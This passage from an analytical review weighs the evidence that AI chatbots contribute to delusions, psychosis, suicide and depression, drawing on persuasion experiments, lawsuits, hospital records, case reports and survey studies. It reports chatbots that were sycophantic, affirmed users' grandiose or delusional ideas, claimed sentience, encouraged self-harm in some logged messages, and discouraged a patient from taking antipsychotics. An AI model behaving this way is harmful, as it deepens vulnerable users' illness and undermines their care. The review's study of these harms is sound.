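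The conversations in the British experiments, which averaged seven turns and nine minutes, gave people much more to consider than the 200-word messages did. According to the 2025 preprint of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, ten to twelve extra claims would account for the whole advantage of conversation. This estimate is rough because the rate comes from comparing persuasive strategies that also differed in other ways.

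Better evidence comes from an experiment in which everyone had a conversation but some chatbots had to write less. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that an unrestricted chatbot was more persuasive than elite debaters. It wrote long replies almost instantly, averaging 294 words in the first study. When the researchers restricted it to about 51 words per message and made it wait about 92 seconds before replying, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points and it did no better than debaters who had received coaching. Conversations lasted about six and a half turns with either version. Making messages shorter and slower therefore reduced persuasion by slightly more than conversation had added in the earlier experiments, though the participants and issues were different.

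Argyle's result may be more compatible with Hackenburg's than it looks. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.5 points. If a message moves opinion by 3 points, a conversation that is 41 to 52 percent more persuasive adds only 1.2 to 1.6 points, which they could easily have missed. The topics probably matter as well, because many Americans have heard the arguments about immigration before, whereas Hackenburg's team used 707 issues, and people may have had less settled views on some of them.

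The results also depend on which text the chatbot is compared with. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,297 parents to a three-minute chat, official health material or nothing. The chatbot was given each parent's main reason for not having vaccinated their child against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. But the official text of about 600 words raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 0.53 standard deviations, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary chatbot and 0.33 for one that wrote short, conversational messages. After 45 days, only the official text still had an effect. The study shows that good written material can match a chatbot, but it does not isolate the effect of conversation, because the chat and the official text differed in content and more parents dropped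 out of the chatbot groups.

Political advertising is another demanding comparison. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports that chatbots in its experiments were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements, once people were exposed to them.

Studies match content across formats in different ways. Walter's readers saw every argument on the list, while the chatbot could use only some of them, so some people who chatted may have seen fewer. Argyle's team compared one-sentence summaries to check that the main argument was similar across formats, which would not show whether one format contained more facts. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled eight results from single messages and four from conversations, and found no significant difference between the two formats. However, it measured how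 AI compared with human persuaders in each format, so conversation could make both more persuasive without changing the result.

For political opinions, then, talking with a chatbot seems to persuade people little more than reading similar arguments, though a modest advantage remains possible.

### Dialogues about conspiracy theories

Conspiracy beliefs are closer to delusions than opinions about tax policy are, since many believers hold them firmly against the evidence. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that a chatbot could weaken such beliefs by discussing the believer's own reasons. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. The comparison group talked to a chatbot about something unrelated. No group read a fixed text, so the experiments could not separate the effect of the conversation from that of the counterevidence.

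*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), a later study by the same researchers, added a group that only read a message. In it, 903 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why they believed it. Some then had a conversation with GPT-5.2 about the theory, some read a single message from it, and others had a chat about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. Belief fell by 14.6 points out of 100 after the conversation, 11.8 after the message and 1.4 after the unrelated chat. The message had about 79 percent of the conversation's effect (uncertainty range 58 to 101 percent), so further exchanges may add a little to the effect or nothing at all.

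GPT-5.2 tailored the message to the reasons each person had given, though people couldn't reply to it. The experiment therefore shows that one tailored reply had most of the effect of several, but not how much effect a generic leaflet would have had.

Their other experiment, with 1,290 people, tested what the chatbot needed to persuade. When the researchers told it to use no evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 for the standard version. Asking it to be brief roughly halved the length of its replies but did not detectably weaken the effect, though the experiment could reliably detect only large differences of about 6 or 7 points. This casts some doubt on the idea that chatbots persuade through volume. A few facts that answer a person's own reasons may matter more than a long list.

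Chatbots can also strengthen false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and told chatbots to argue for or against it. In the first study, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 percent in a single conversation.

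A second conversation, in which the chatbot corrected its own false claims, lowered that person's belief to 10 percent. In the first study, corrections left average belief 5.8 points below its starting level. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote the theories, it mostly refused, and belief fell by 14 points. The harm in these experiments was large, but it depended on the instructions and the model, and immediate correction could undo it.

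Those experiments show that a chatbot can make people believe something false. Because every group had a conversation, the experiments can't show whether reading the same claims would have done so just as well. The chatbots also pushed towards a conclusion the researchers had chosen, whereas in the feedback argument the user supplies the belief and the chatbot builds on it.

### From opinions to delusions and suicide

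A change of 10 points in a healthy volunteer's opinion is weak evidence about psychosis. People with delusions typically hold them with great conviction, and the delusions often concern their own lives, such as a belief that the neighbours are plotting against them. The volunteers in these experiments discussed public questions for minutes, and many had little at stake. The conspiracy experiments also do not settle how a chatbot would affect someone with psychosis, because a firm belief in a popular theory is usually not a clinical delusion.

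It is also uncertain whether changing people's beliefs changes their behaviour. All the interventions in the HPV trial raised parents' intentions to vaccinate their child at first, but none increased the number who reported doing so. In the last of the experiments that promoted conspiracy theories, beliefs shifted substantially, but willingness to share posts supporting the theories changed much less. However, chatbots in the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. Conversation can therefore affect behaviour, but giving a little money to charity is very different from attempting suicide, and these experiments provide no estimate of a chatbot's effect on suicide.

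If conversation strongly affected belief regardless of content, these experiments should have found a large gap between chatting and reading. They didn't, so anyone who thinks that replies are especially dangerous needs a more specific reason, such as long exposure, emotional attachment or a vulnerability that the volunteers lacked.

Interactivity may matter more for feelings than for opinions. In an experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants talked to a chatbot or a person, watched YouTube videos of their choice, or did nothing. A review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), reports that AI companions eased loneliness more than YouTube did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The videos also differed from the chatbot conversations in content, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interactivity, but being answered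 plausibly helps a lonely person. That comfort could also lead someone to rely on the chatbot.

Feelings can also change how much of a medium people use. Most of these experiments fix the length of the session or limit the number of turns, so they cannot measure any harm that arises because people stay longer with something that answers them. Hackenburg's British participants could leave after two turns without losing their fee, yet they stayed for seven on average. In the HPV trial, by contrast, 72 parents in the chatbot groups started the survey but did not finish the main part, compared with 9 in the group that read the official text. Whether interactivity increases exposure probably depends on whether people want the conversation.

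### The missing experiment

No yoked study has yet tested affirmation. Such a study would recruit healthy adults with an ordinary suspicion, for example that a friend has been avoiding them. Half would talk to a chatbot, and half would read the transcript of someone with a similar suspicion. In each half, the chatbot would be affirming for some participants and neutral for the rest. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies had similar effects whether people chatted live or only read the replies, but they tested the two in separate experiments, and the readers did not see transcripts of the live chats.

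The four groups matter because conversation might change people's beliefs even without affirmation. In this invented result, the numbers are average changes in conviction on a 100-point scale:

| | Affirming | Neutral | Effect of affirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk to the chatbot | +12 | −2 | 14 |
| Read a matched transcript | +7 | +1 | 6 |

Affirmation raised conviction by 14 points in conversation and 6 points on the page. This 8-point difference is the relevant measure for the feedback argument. Comparing only the affirming groups suggests that taking part adds 5 points, but that comparison leaves out the 3 points by which talking to the neutral chatbot lowered conviction relative to reading.

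Such a study would have to be fairly large. An estimate that combines four group averages needs about twice as many people per group as a comparison of two, or roughly 32/*d*² to detect a difference of *d* standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.2, about the size of the gap between dialogue and a single message in *Just the Facts*, would take 800 people per group, or 3,200 in all. The researchers would also need to choose the main outcome in advance, end with a correction, and check participants' distress and sleep over the following days. A fifth group could read a text written for each person beforehand, to show how much of any difference arises because people's own conversations fit them better.

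Even this design would miss one way interactivity could do harm, which is by producing material that wouldn't otherwise exist. The readers' transcripts exist only because someone else talked to the chatbot. Outside the laboratory, a man who suspects his neighbours of a plot can't find a book about those neighbours, but a chatbot can write page after page about them for him. A sixth group that searched the web about their suspicion instead would help to show how much this matters.

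## What individual cases and clinical records can show

The experiments that compared talking with reading recruited volunteers who were mostly well. People who became delusional or suicidal while using a chatbot appear instead in lawsuits, news stories, hospital records and donated chat logs. These sources describe serious harm directly, but almost all start with someone who has already been harmed.

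### What families and states allege

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) mentions two teenage suicides that the press covered widely. One was that of Sewell Setzer III, who was 14 and had used Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued its maker, Character Technologies, in 2024, alleging that the product was addictive and manipulative. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead. At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a legal wrong. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what had caused Sewell's death.

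After 16-year-old Adam Raine died by suicide, his parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts and drawn him away from his family. OpenAI denies causing his death. It told the court that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Earlier suicidal thoughts would be consistent with selection, in which people already at risk turn to chatbots. But they wouldn't rule out harm from ChatGPT, because a boy who is already suicidal may also be the person most affected by a bad reply.

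Other families have since sued. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI in San Francisco. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reports that whether the company can be held legally responsible is still unsettled there.

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI. They accuse the company of giving dangerous medical advice and exposing vulnerable users to harmful conversations, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). They also allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions and helped people plan violence. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that its protections for young users are better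 than those of many competitors (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

The eight suits are not independent investigations, because the states share the same lawyers. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the complaints. A state can often win a consumer protection case by showing that a company misled people about safety, without proving that the product made any particular person ill.

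### How cases reach the newspapers

For *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) searched Google News for articles about specific people whose mental health had worsened around the time they used a chatbot. They found 71 articles about 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with full information on severity, 35 were about a suicide and 12 about a psychiatric hospitalization. Deaths made up 19 of the 21 articles about minors, compared with 17 of the 35 about adults.

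These figures describe news coverage better than they describe harm. The 61 reports cover only 36 cases, so a case that several newspapers covered could count several times. Editors are also more likely to run a story about a teenager's death than one about an adult who struggled for a month and recovered. Just over half of the reports relied on chat logs or screenshots, and only one cited police or medical documents. A reporter without medical records may never learn that someone had stopped taking medication or had a family history of schizophrenia.

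### Four roles a chatbot can have

"AI psychosis" covers several situations that differ in how much the chatbot matters. The Harvard psychiatrist John Torous and two co-authors distinguish four roles a chatbot can have, which he explains in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?*. The last column below restates each role as a claim about what would have happened without the chatbot.

| Role | What the chatbot does | The same person without it |
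|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Triggers symptoms in someone with no history of psychosis | Would have stayed well, at least for the time being |
| Amplifier | Worsens symptoms that already exist | Would have been ill, but less severely |
| Co-author | Develops a story with the user that encourages risky action | Might have had the same beliefs without acting on them |
| Object | Becomes what the delusion is about | Would have been just as ill, perhaps with a different delusion |

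Torous illustrates the co-author role with the case of a British teenager who broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen. Court records showed that a chatbot had supported his idea that he was an assassin. For the object role, Torous describes someone developing schizophrenia who comes to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. Taking the chatbot away would probably not stop the illness.

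The object role is much older than chatbots. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* points out that patients have long believed that radio, television or websites were sending them messages, and few people would conclude that radio causes psychosis. But interactivity makes a practical difference to treatment. Torous can convincingly tell a patient that the television isn't talking to them, but can't say the same of a chatbot, because it does reply.

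Heavy use can also be a symptom. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), has a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic, and nobody thinks the showers cause the mania. In an article by UCSF (2026), he says that intense chatbot use could similarly be a symptom, or it could trigger an illness, or make an existing one start sooner or get worse.

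### Searching hospital records

Hospital records include people whom no journalist or lawyer has heard of. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They looked for patients who had both a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder and a note containing an AI-related word. After they discarded incidental matches, 73 patients remained.

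The researchers judged that chatbot use had worsened the psychosis of 28 of these patients. Another 28 had delusions involving AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used chatbots for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes. Among the 28 with AI-associated psychosis, 17 (60.7 percent) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 8 of the 28 who had delusions about AI and 3 of the 17 ordinary users.

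Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. That is plausible, but the way doctors take notes could produce the same pattern. A doctor who meets someone with new psychosis will ask what has changed recently and write down the answer. A remark about using a chatbot for recipes is more likely to come up at a routine appointment with someone who has been ill for years. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know how many other first-episode patients had used chatbots without getting worse.

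The researchers classed the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 of the 28 cases, an object in 6, a catalyst in 3 and a co-author in none. One case fitted no role. Few cases had a catalyst even though most patients were in a first episode. A first episode often follows months of milder symptoms, so a chatbot can amplify an illness that nobody has diagnosed yet. The definitions also limited how many chatbots could count as catalysts, because the researchers reserved that role for cases involving previously healthy people, and 25 of the 28 patients had a history of taking psychiatric medication.

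These labels are weaker evidence than the numbers make them look. A researcher who calls a chatbot an amplifier assumes that the patient would have been less ill without it, and a doctor's note can't show that. Two raters agreed on the chatbot's role in 83 percent of cases, but they did not have the patients' chat logs and could both have been wrong.

Of the 28 cases, 24 appeared in the notes after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That model was known for sycophancy, and OpenAI later withdrew it from ChatGPT. However, more than half of the study period came after the release, and both chatbot use and press coverage were growing. Bergson and colleagues say their design cannot establish causation.

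The 28 patients were 0.013 percent of the 215,712 people who received mental health care there. This percentage doesn't measure a chatbot user's risk of psychosis, because the 215,712 include people who never used a chatbot and the 28 include only people whose doctors wrote about it. It also can't be compared directly with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 percent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which counts users in one week rather than patients over more than three years.

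A Danish team led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard had already run a similar search. Petrova (2026) reports in *AI and mental health* that the team looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings in the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients treated between September 2022 and June 2025. The words appeared in the notes of 126 patients. The researchers judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of them, including 11 with worsened delusions, 6 with suicidal thoughts or self-harm and 5 with eating disorders.

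They also found 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as understanding their symptoms or easing loneliness, and 20 who had used them for practical tasks. These counts don't show whether chatbots harm patients as often as they help them. The 126 patients are only about 0.2 percent of those whose records the team searched, so most chatbot use must be missing from the notes. Patients have no reason to tell a psychiatrist that they planned a holiday with ChatGPT, and doctors probably wrote down what seemed medically relevant.

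### Chat logs from people who say they came to harm

Doctors' notes rarely record what the chatbot wrote. Moore's team obtained full conversations from 19 people, totaling 391,562 messages. Some participants answered a survey for people who felt a chatbot had harmed them, others came through the Human Line Project, and journalists referred a few. The researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion, which is why all 19 users showed such signs.

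A language model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked some of the labels by hand. More than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way. In about 37 percent, the chatbot said that the user or the user's ideas had grand significance, and in 21 percent it presented itself as sentient. About half the logs involved a new pseudoscientific theory, such as a method of travelling faster than light.

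Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to help in 56 percent of those cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in about 10 percent. The team checked every message that the model had flagged as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 of 81 as suicidal but only 82 of 133 as violent, so the results for categories that nobody checked in full warrant caution.

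Moore and colleagues provide good evidence that chatbots affirm delusions in real conversations, as they did with simulated patients. For example, after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became much more likely to express it too and to claim sentience. These findings support the feedback argument's claim about how chatbots respond to users. However, sycophancy may be nearly as common in ordinary chats, such as those about cover letters. The researchers studied no logs from similar users who stayed well, so they cannot say whether these replies distinguish harmful conversations from harmless ones.

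The same difficulty affects their finding about conversation length. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely both to talk about love and to stay. Moore and colleagues treat the association as a correlation and call for studies that can test causes.

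### Stopping and restarting

A single person can sometimes serve as their own comparison. If a rash appears when a patient takes a drug, fades when they stop and returns when they restart, doctors have good reason to suspect the drug. Stopping the drug is called a dechallenge, and restarting it is called a rechallenge. The patient's genes and childhood cannot explain why the rash comes and goes, because they stay the same throughout, but something else that changes at the same times as the drug could explain it.

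*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), one of the first detailed case reports of AI-associated psychosis, includes such a sequence. It describes Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis or mania. She took an antidepressant and a stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. After 36 hours on call with too little sleep, she started using GPT-4o and asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself.

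She spent another sleepless night pressing the chatbot to "unlock" her brother. It warned her that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and reassured her she was not crazy. A few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, believing she could communicate with him. Doctors treated her with antipsychotics and the delusions went away, but they returned three months later.

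| Period | Delusions | Chatbot | Sleep | Stimulant and antidepressant | Antipsychotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first admission | Yes | Heavy use | Very little | Taking both | No |
| End of hospital treatment | No | Paused | Treated | Stopped or reduced | Yes |
| After discharge | None reported | Resumed | No loss reported | Restarted | Stopped |
| Before the second admission | Yes | Heavy use | Little, because of air travel | Taking both | No |

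The patient's delusions went away when she stopped using ChatGPT and came back after she started again. They also went away after she stopped the stimulant and started an antipsychotic, and came back after she resumed the stimulant and stopped the antipsychotic. Stimulants can provoke psychosis, and stopping an antipsychotic can lead to relapse. Her loss of sleep came closest to the second episode, after she had already gone back to the chatbot and her earlier medication. Pierre and colleagues also report that the second set of delusions arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, which by then ran on GPT-5, a model she found much harder to manipulate.

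The first episode is better evidence against the chatbot. Pierre and colleagues read the logs and concluded that ChatGPT had helped the delusion to form, rather than merely being its subject. That shows the chatbot influenced what she believed. It is much harder to judge whether she would have become psychotic that week anyway, with some other belief.

Sleep loss can be a rival explanation, but it can also be one of the ways a chatbot causes harm. The hours she lost while on call had nothing to do with the chatbot, so they may account for part of what followed. She lost the next night while talking to it, and if she would otherwise have gone to bed, the chatbot harmed her partly by keeping her awake. A researcher who statistically removed all the effects of sleep would also remove that harm from the estimate.

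To separate the causes, doctors would have to restart one factor at a time, preferably several times and in random order. Researchers do this for some stable conditions, such as chronic pain, but trying to bring back someone's psychosis would be unethical.

Two other cases concern the course of an illness more than its start. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a British man in his 30s who became manic after taking several recreational drugs. ChatGPT told him that he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness" and discouraged him from taking his prescribed antipsychotic. He refused it at first, citing the chatbot's advice. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of the episode, but the chatbot may have delayed his treatment. He recovered under a care plan that banned ChatGPT, but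 he was also getting medication, sleep and therapy.

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. After six weeks of treatment his symptoms had improved little, and he had started spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. The illness came first, so the heavy chatbot use did not trigger it. The chatbot use might have hindered his recovery, or he might have withdrawn to the chatbot because the treatment was not working.

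### How many cases coincidence would produce

A striking case is less informative if many similar ones would have occurred without chatbots. According to Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, about 26.6 people per 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year. Applied to a billion users, that rate gives

1,000,000,000 × 26.6 / 100,000 = 266,000 new cases a year

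even if chatbots have no effect on anyone. That is about 730 a day. If only one in 100 of these people talked to a chatbot at length about their delusions as they fell ill, there would be 2,660 disturbing chat logs every year, many times the number of cases in all the studies above.

The true figure could be well above or below 266,000, because rates differ between countries and age groups, and chatbot users are not a random sample of the world's population. Psychosis often begins in early adulthood, when many people use chatbots, which would raise the figure.

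A high base rate doesn't show that chatbots are harmless. If they raised users' risk by 5 percent, they would cause about 13,300 extra cases a year.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, tried to estimate how common AI-associated psychosis is. For Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, he asked readers to take a survey without telling them its subject, and got 4,156 responses. He asked whether they, their family, their co-workers or any of their 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis. If each response covered about 150 people, the survey covered 623,400. Readers reported 77 cases, or about 1 in 8,000, which he rounded to 1 in 10,000 a year.

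Alexander tested the method by also asking about people named Michael and people with an identical twin, and the answers came close to the known rates. This suggests that 150 is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't show that readers know which of their acquaintances are delusional, because delusions are much easier to hide than a name.

Sixty of the descriptions were clear enough to sort and seemed to fit. In 19, the person already had a psychotic illness, and in another 19 they had other major risk factors. Sixteen people had picked up odd ideas but otherwise remained mostly normal. Only six had apparently become fully psychotic with no earlier warning signs, so Alexander put the strict rate at about 1 in 100,000 a year, which is about 4 percent of Jongsma's base rate. The estimate is based on six second-hand descriptions, and some of those people might have become ill anyway.

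Torous, who treats psychosis at a Boston hospital, expected a wave of patients when the press began to write about AI psychosis, but it never came. He thinks cases in which a chatbot is the catalyst are very rare.

His experience is evidence against a large effect but not against a small one. Suppose a city of a million people has 266 new cases of psychosis a year, and half of its residents use chatbots. If chatbots doubled users' risk, there would be about 133 extra cases, and the city's psychiatrists would surely notice. If chatbots raised the risk by 10 percent, there would be about 13 extra cases, which is less than the ordinary variation from one year to the next.

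Østergaard had earlier taken a more worried view than Torous. In Aarhus University's *New research*, he says his team saw "only the tip of the iceberg", because it could identify only cases that doctors had written down. He is surely right that records miss cases, since the doctors did not routinely ask about chatbots. But the records also miss patients who used chatbots without harm or with some benefit, so undercounting alone doesn't show that chatbots are more dangerous than they appear from the records. He acknowledges that a causal link is hard to prove, but thinks enough is known to warn people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. That advice seems sensible, because a doctor can recommend caution on weaker evidence than a causal estimate requires.

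### From a general risk to one plaintiff

Courts have to decide individual cases even when the science is incomplete. Lawyers distinguish general causation, whether something can cause a type of harm, from specific causation, whether it caused this plaintiff's harm. The usual standard of proof in civil cases is "more likely true than not", which means a probability above 50 percent.

Courts sometimes use the relative risk, RR, to get from the general question to the specific one. Under certain conditions, the probability that the exposure caused an exposed person's illness is

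(RR − 1) / RR

Suppose 10 in every 10,000 unexposed people have a breakdown in a year, and the relative risk is 1.5. Among 10,000 exposed people there will be 15 breakdowns, of which 10 would have happened anyway. The exposure caused the other 5, so the probability that it caused any one of the 15 is 5/15, or 33 percent. If the relative risk is 2, the exposure will have caused 10 of 20 breakdowns, and the probability is exactly 50 percent. A plaintiff who relies on the relative risk alone therefore needs one above 2 to show that the exposure more likely than not caused the breakdown. *Epidemiological evidence in law* explains this reasoning in a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court case about smoking and lung cancer.

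The formula works only if the relative risk reflects cause and effect. In the invented population described at the start, heavy users had 2.5 times the risk of a crisis, although the chatbot had no effect on anyone. The formula would still give 1.5/2.5, or 60 percent, so every heavy user who had a crisis could win a case against a harmless product.

The formula's result can also be too low. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* points out that courts count an exposure as a cause if the harm would otherwise have happened later, and warns against treating the excess share of cases as the probability of causation. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* shows how the two can differ. Suppose the exposure caused 4 of the 10 people who would have broken down anyway to do so six months earlier, but within the same year. These 4 cases don't change the yearly total, so the relative risk is still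 1.5 and the formula still gives 33 percent. Yet the exposure contributed to 9 of the 15 breakdowns, or 60 percent. This matters for psychosis because one of Sarma's possibilities is that chatbots make people ill sooner.

For that reason, *Epidemiological evidence in law* treats the result as a minimum. A relative risk below 2 does not defeat a claim, because other evidence may still make causation more likely than not. The result also applies only to a plaintiff who resembles the people in the study. An average over all users may be a poor estimate of the risk to a teenager with a history of depression who talked to a chatbot for hours every night.

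No study described here provides a relative risk for psychosis or suicide that a court could put into the formula. Even a good study would usually compare using a chatbot with not using one, while many plaintiffs claim that a safer design would have prevented the harm. Their lawyers therefore depend heavily on the individual record. A log in which someone refuses treatment and cites the chatbot's advice makes it more likely that the chatbot contributed. If a diary describes the person's delusion before their first conversation with the chatbot, it is less likely that the chatbot started the delusion, though it could still have made it worse.

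## Separating selection from effect in surveys and user histories

Estimating a relative risk requires data that include people who stayed well. Surveys and the public posting histories of chatbot users both do. But in both, people chose how much to use a chatbot, so heavy users may have been worse off to begin with. Two studies of depression by the same team, published four months apart, reached different results partly because the team handled this problem differently in each.

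### A link between AI use and depression

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey of 20,847 people in April and May 2025. The researchers measured depression with the PHQ-9, a nine-question form scored from 0 to 27, where 10 or more means at least moderate depression. After adjusting for age, gender, income and other background traits, they found that people who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it, and people who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. Daily users had 29 percent higher odds of at least moderate depression than everyone else.

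Time spent on social media did not explain the link between AI use and depression scores. Only personal use was associated with higher scores, while use for work or school was not. This could be because people turn to AI for comfort when their mood is low, or because personal conversations with AI are harmful.

The survey measured AI use and mood at the same time, so it cannot show which came first. It also cannot rule out differences in earlier psychiatric illness. Perlis and colleagues say their results are "equally consistent" with depression leading to AI use or with neither causing the other.

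### How to imitate a trial

In May 2026 the team used target trial emulation to try to get closer to cause and effect, in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026). In this method, researchers write the protocol of the randomized trial they would have liked to run, then follow it as closely as existing data allow. Their data came from three survey waves between June 2024 and January 2025, so they are older than the data in the January paper.

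| Part of the protocol | Ideal trial | Emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | American adults | 19,099 adults in an online survey |
| Strategies compared | Use AI at least several times a week, or less often | The same, according to what people said they already did |
| Assignment | Random | Weighting to make the groups alike |
| Start of follow-up | Day of assignment | Baseline survey |
| Outcome | Later PHQ-9 score | The same, for the 3,109 people who returned |

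Weighting replaces the coin toss. In the invented population described at the start, 30 percent of vulnerable people and 10 percent of the rest used a chatbot heavily, and the chatbot had no effect. To weight them, a researcher divides 1 by the probability that someone of that kind would have made the same choice. Each vulnerable heavy user then counts as 1/0.3, or about 3.3 people, and each other heavy user counts as 10. The heavy users now represent the whole million, with

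600/0.3 + 95/0.1 = 2,950 crises.

The weighted total for light users and non-users, calculated in the same way, is 1,400/0.7 + 855/0.9 = 2,950. Weighting lowers the relative risk from 2.5 to 1, the correct value, but it cannot balance a trait that the survey did not measure.

Under the protocol, researchers must also decide when follow-up starts, which prevents some mistakes that weighting cannot fix. If they defined companion users as people who have kept a companion chatbot for a year, anyone who had a breakdown in the second month and deleted the app would not count as a user, and the app would look safer than it was.

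Emulations have a fairly good record in medicine. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, compared 106 emulated results with those of the trials they imitated. In 79 percent of pairs, the two results differed by no more than chance could explain, and this rose to 87 percent when the emulation closely followed the trial's design. This test is lenient, because two imprecise results can pass it even when they are far apart. Almost all the treatments were drugs, and the review excluded behavioural interventions because they are hard to standardize and measure. A prescription record gives much more information about what a patient took than a survey answer like "several times a week" gives about what someone did with AI.

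### What the emulated trial rules out

The change in depression score was 0.18 points lower among people who used AI at least several times a week than among other people (95 percent confidence interval −0.94 to 0.59), so the study found no significant effect in either direction. The researchers, quoted in HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression*, suggest that earlier survey findings "may have arisen from confounding".

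That is plausible. The January survey's differences of about one point are above the top of the emulation's interval, so the emulation is evidence against an average effect that large. However, the January survey compared daily users with people who never used AI, whereas the emulation's comparison group included occasional users.

The emulation also started with people who were already using AI. If AI had raised a woman's score from 5 to 7 before the baseline survey and kept it there, the study would have recorded no change. A stronger design would start follow-up when people first use AI, just as a drug trial starts it when participants begin treatment.

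Only 16.3 percent of participants returned for follow-up, so the study could miss harm if those who got worse were less likely to return. Suppose AI use made one frequent user in ten worse by 5 points and had no effect on the rest, so that the average harm was 0.5 points. If 5 percent of the harmed users returned and 17.6 percent of the others did, the overall return rate would be 16.3 percent, as in the study. But the average harm among those who returned would be only about 0.15 points. Weighting for people's characteristics at baseline could not fully correct this, because the harm came later.

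The exposure measure also grouped someone who used AI to write spreadsheet formulas with someone who talked to it every night about wanting to die. If only the second kind of use is harmful, grouping the two makes the measured effect smaller.

Even a precise average would not rule out serious harm to a minority. If AI use raised scores by 10 points for one in 20 frequent users, enough to take someone from no symptoms to moderate depression, the average would rise by 0.5 points, which is inside the interval.

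The study was far too small to detect rarer harms. If frequent users returned at the same rate as everyone else, the final analysis included about 470 of them. At the base rate given earlier, we would expect about 0.12 new cases of psychotic disorder among them in a year. The study is useful evidence against a large average effect of ordinary AI use on depression, but it provides almost no evidence about AI-associated psychosis or suicide.

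### Replika users before and after their first post

Companion chatbots are closer to what critics worry about. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied users of Replika, one of the most popular companion chatbots, through their public Reddit posts. They collected 47,923 posts from the largest Replika forum and identified 3,451 people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep". They treated each person's first post or comment in a Replika forum as the start of use, then gathered everything that person had written on Reddit in the year before and the year after.

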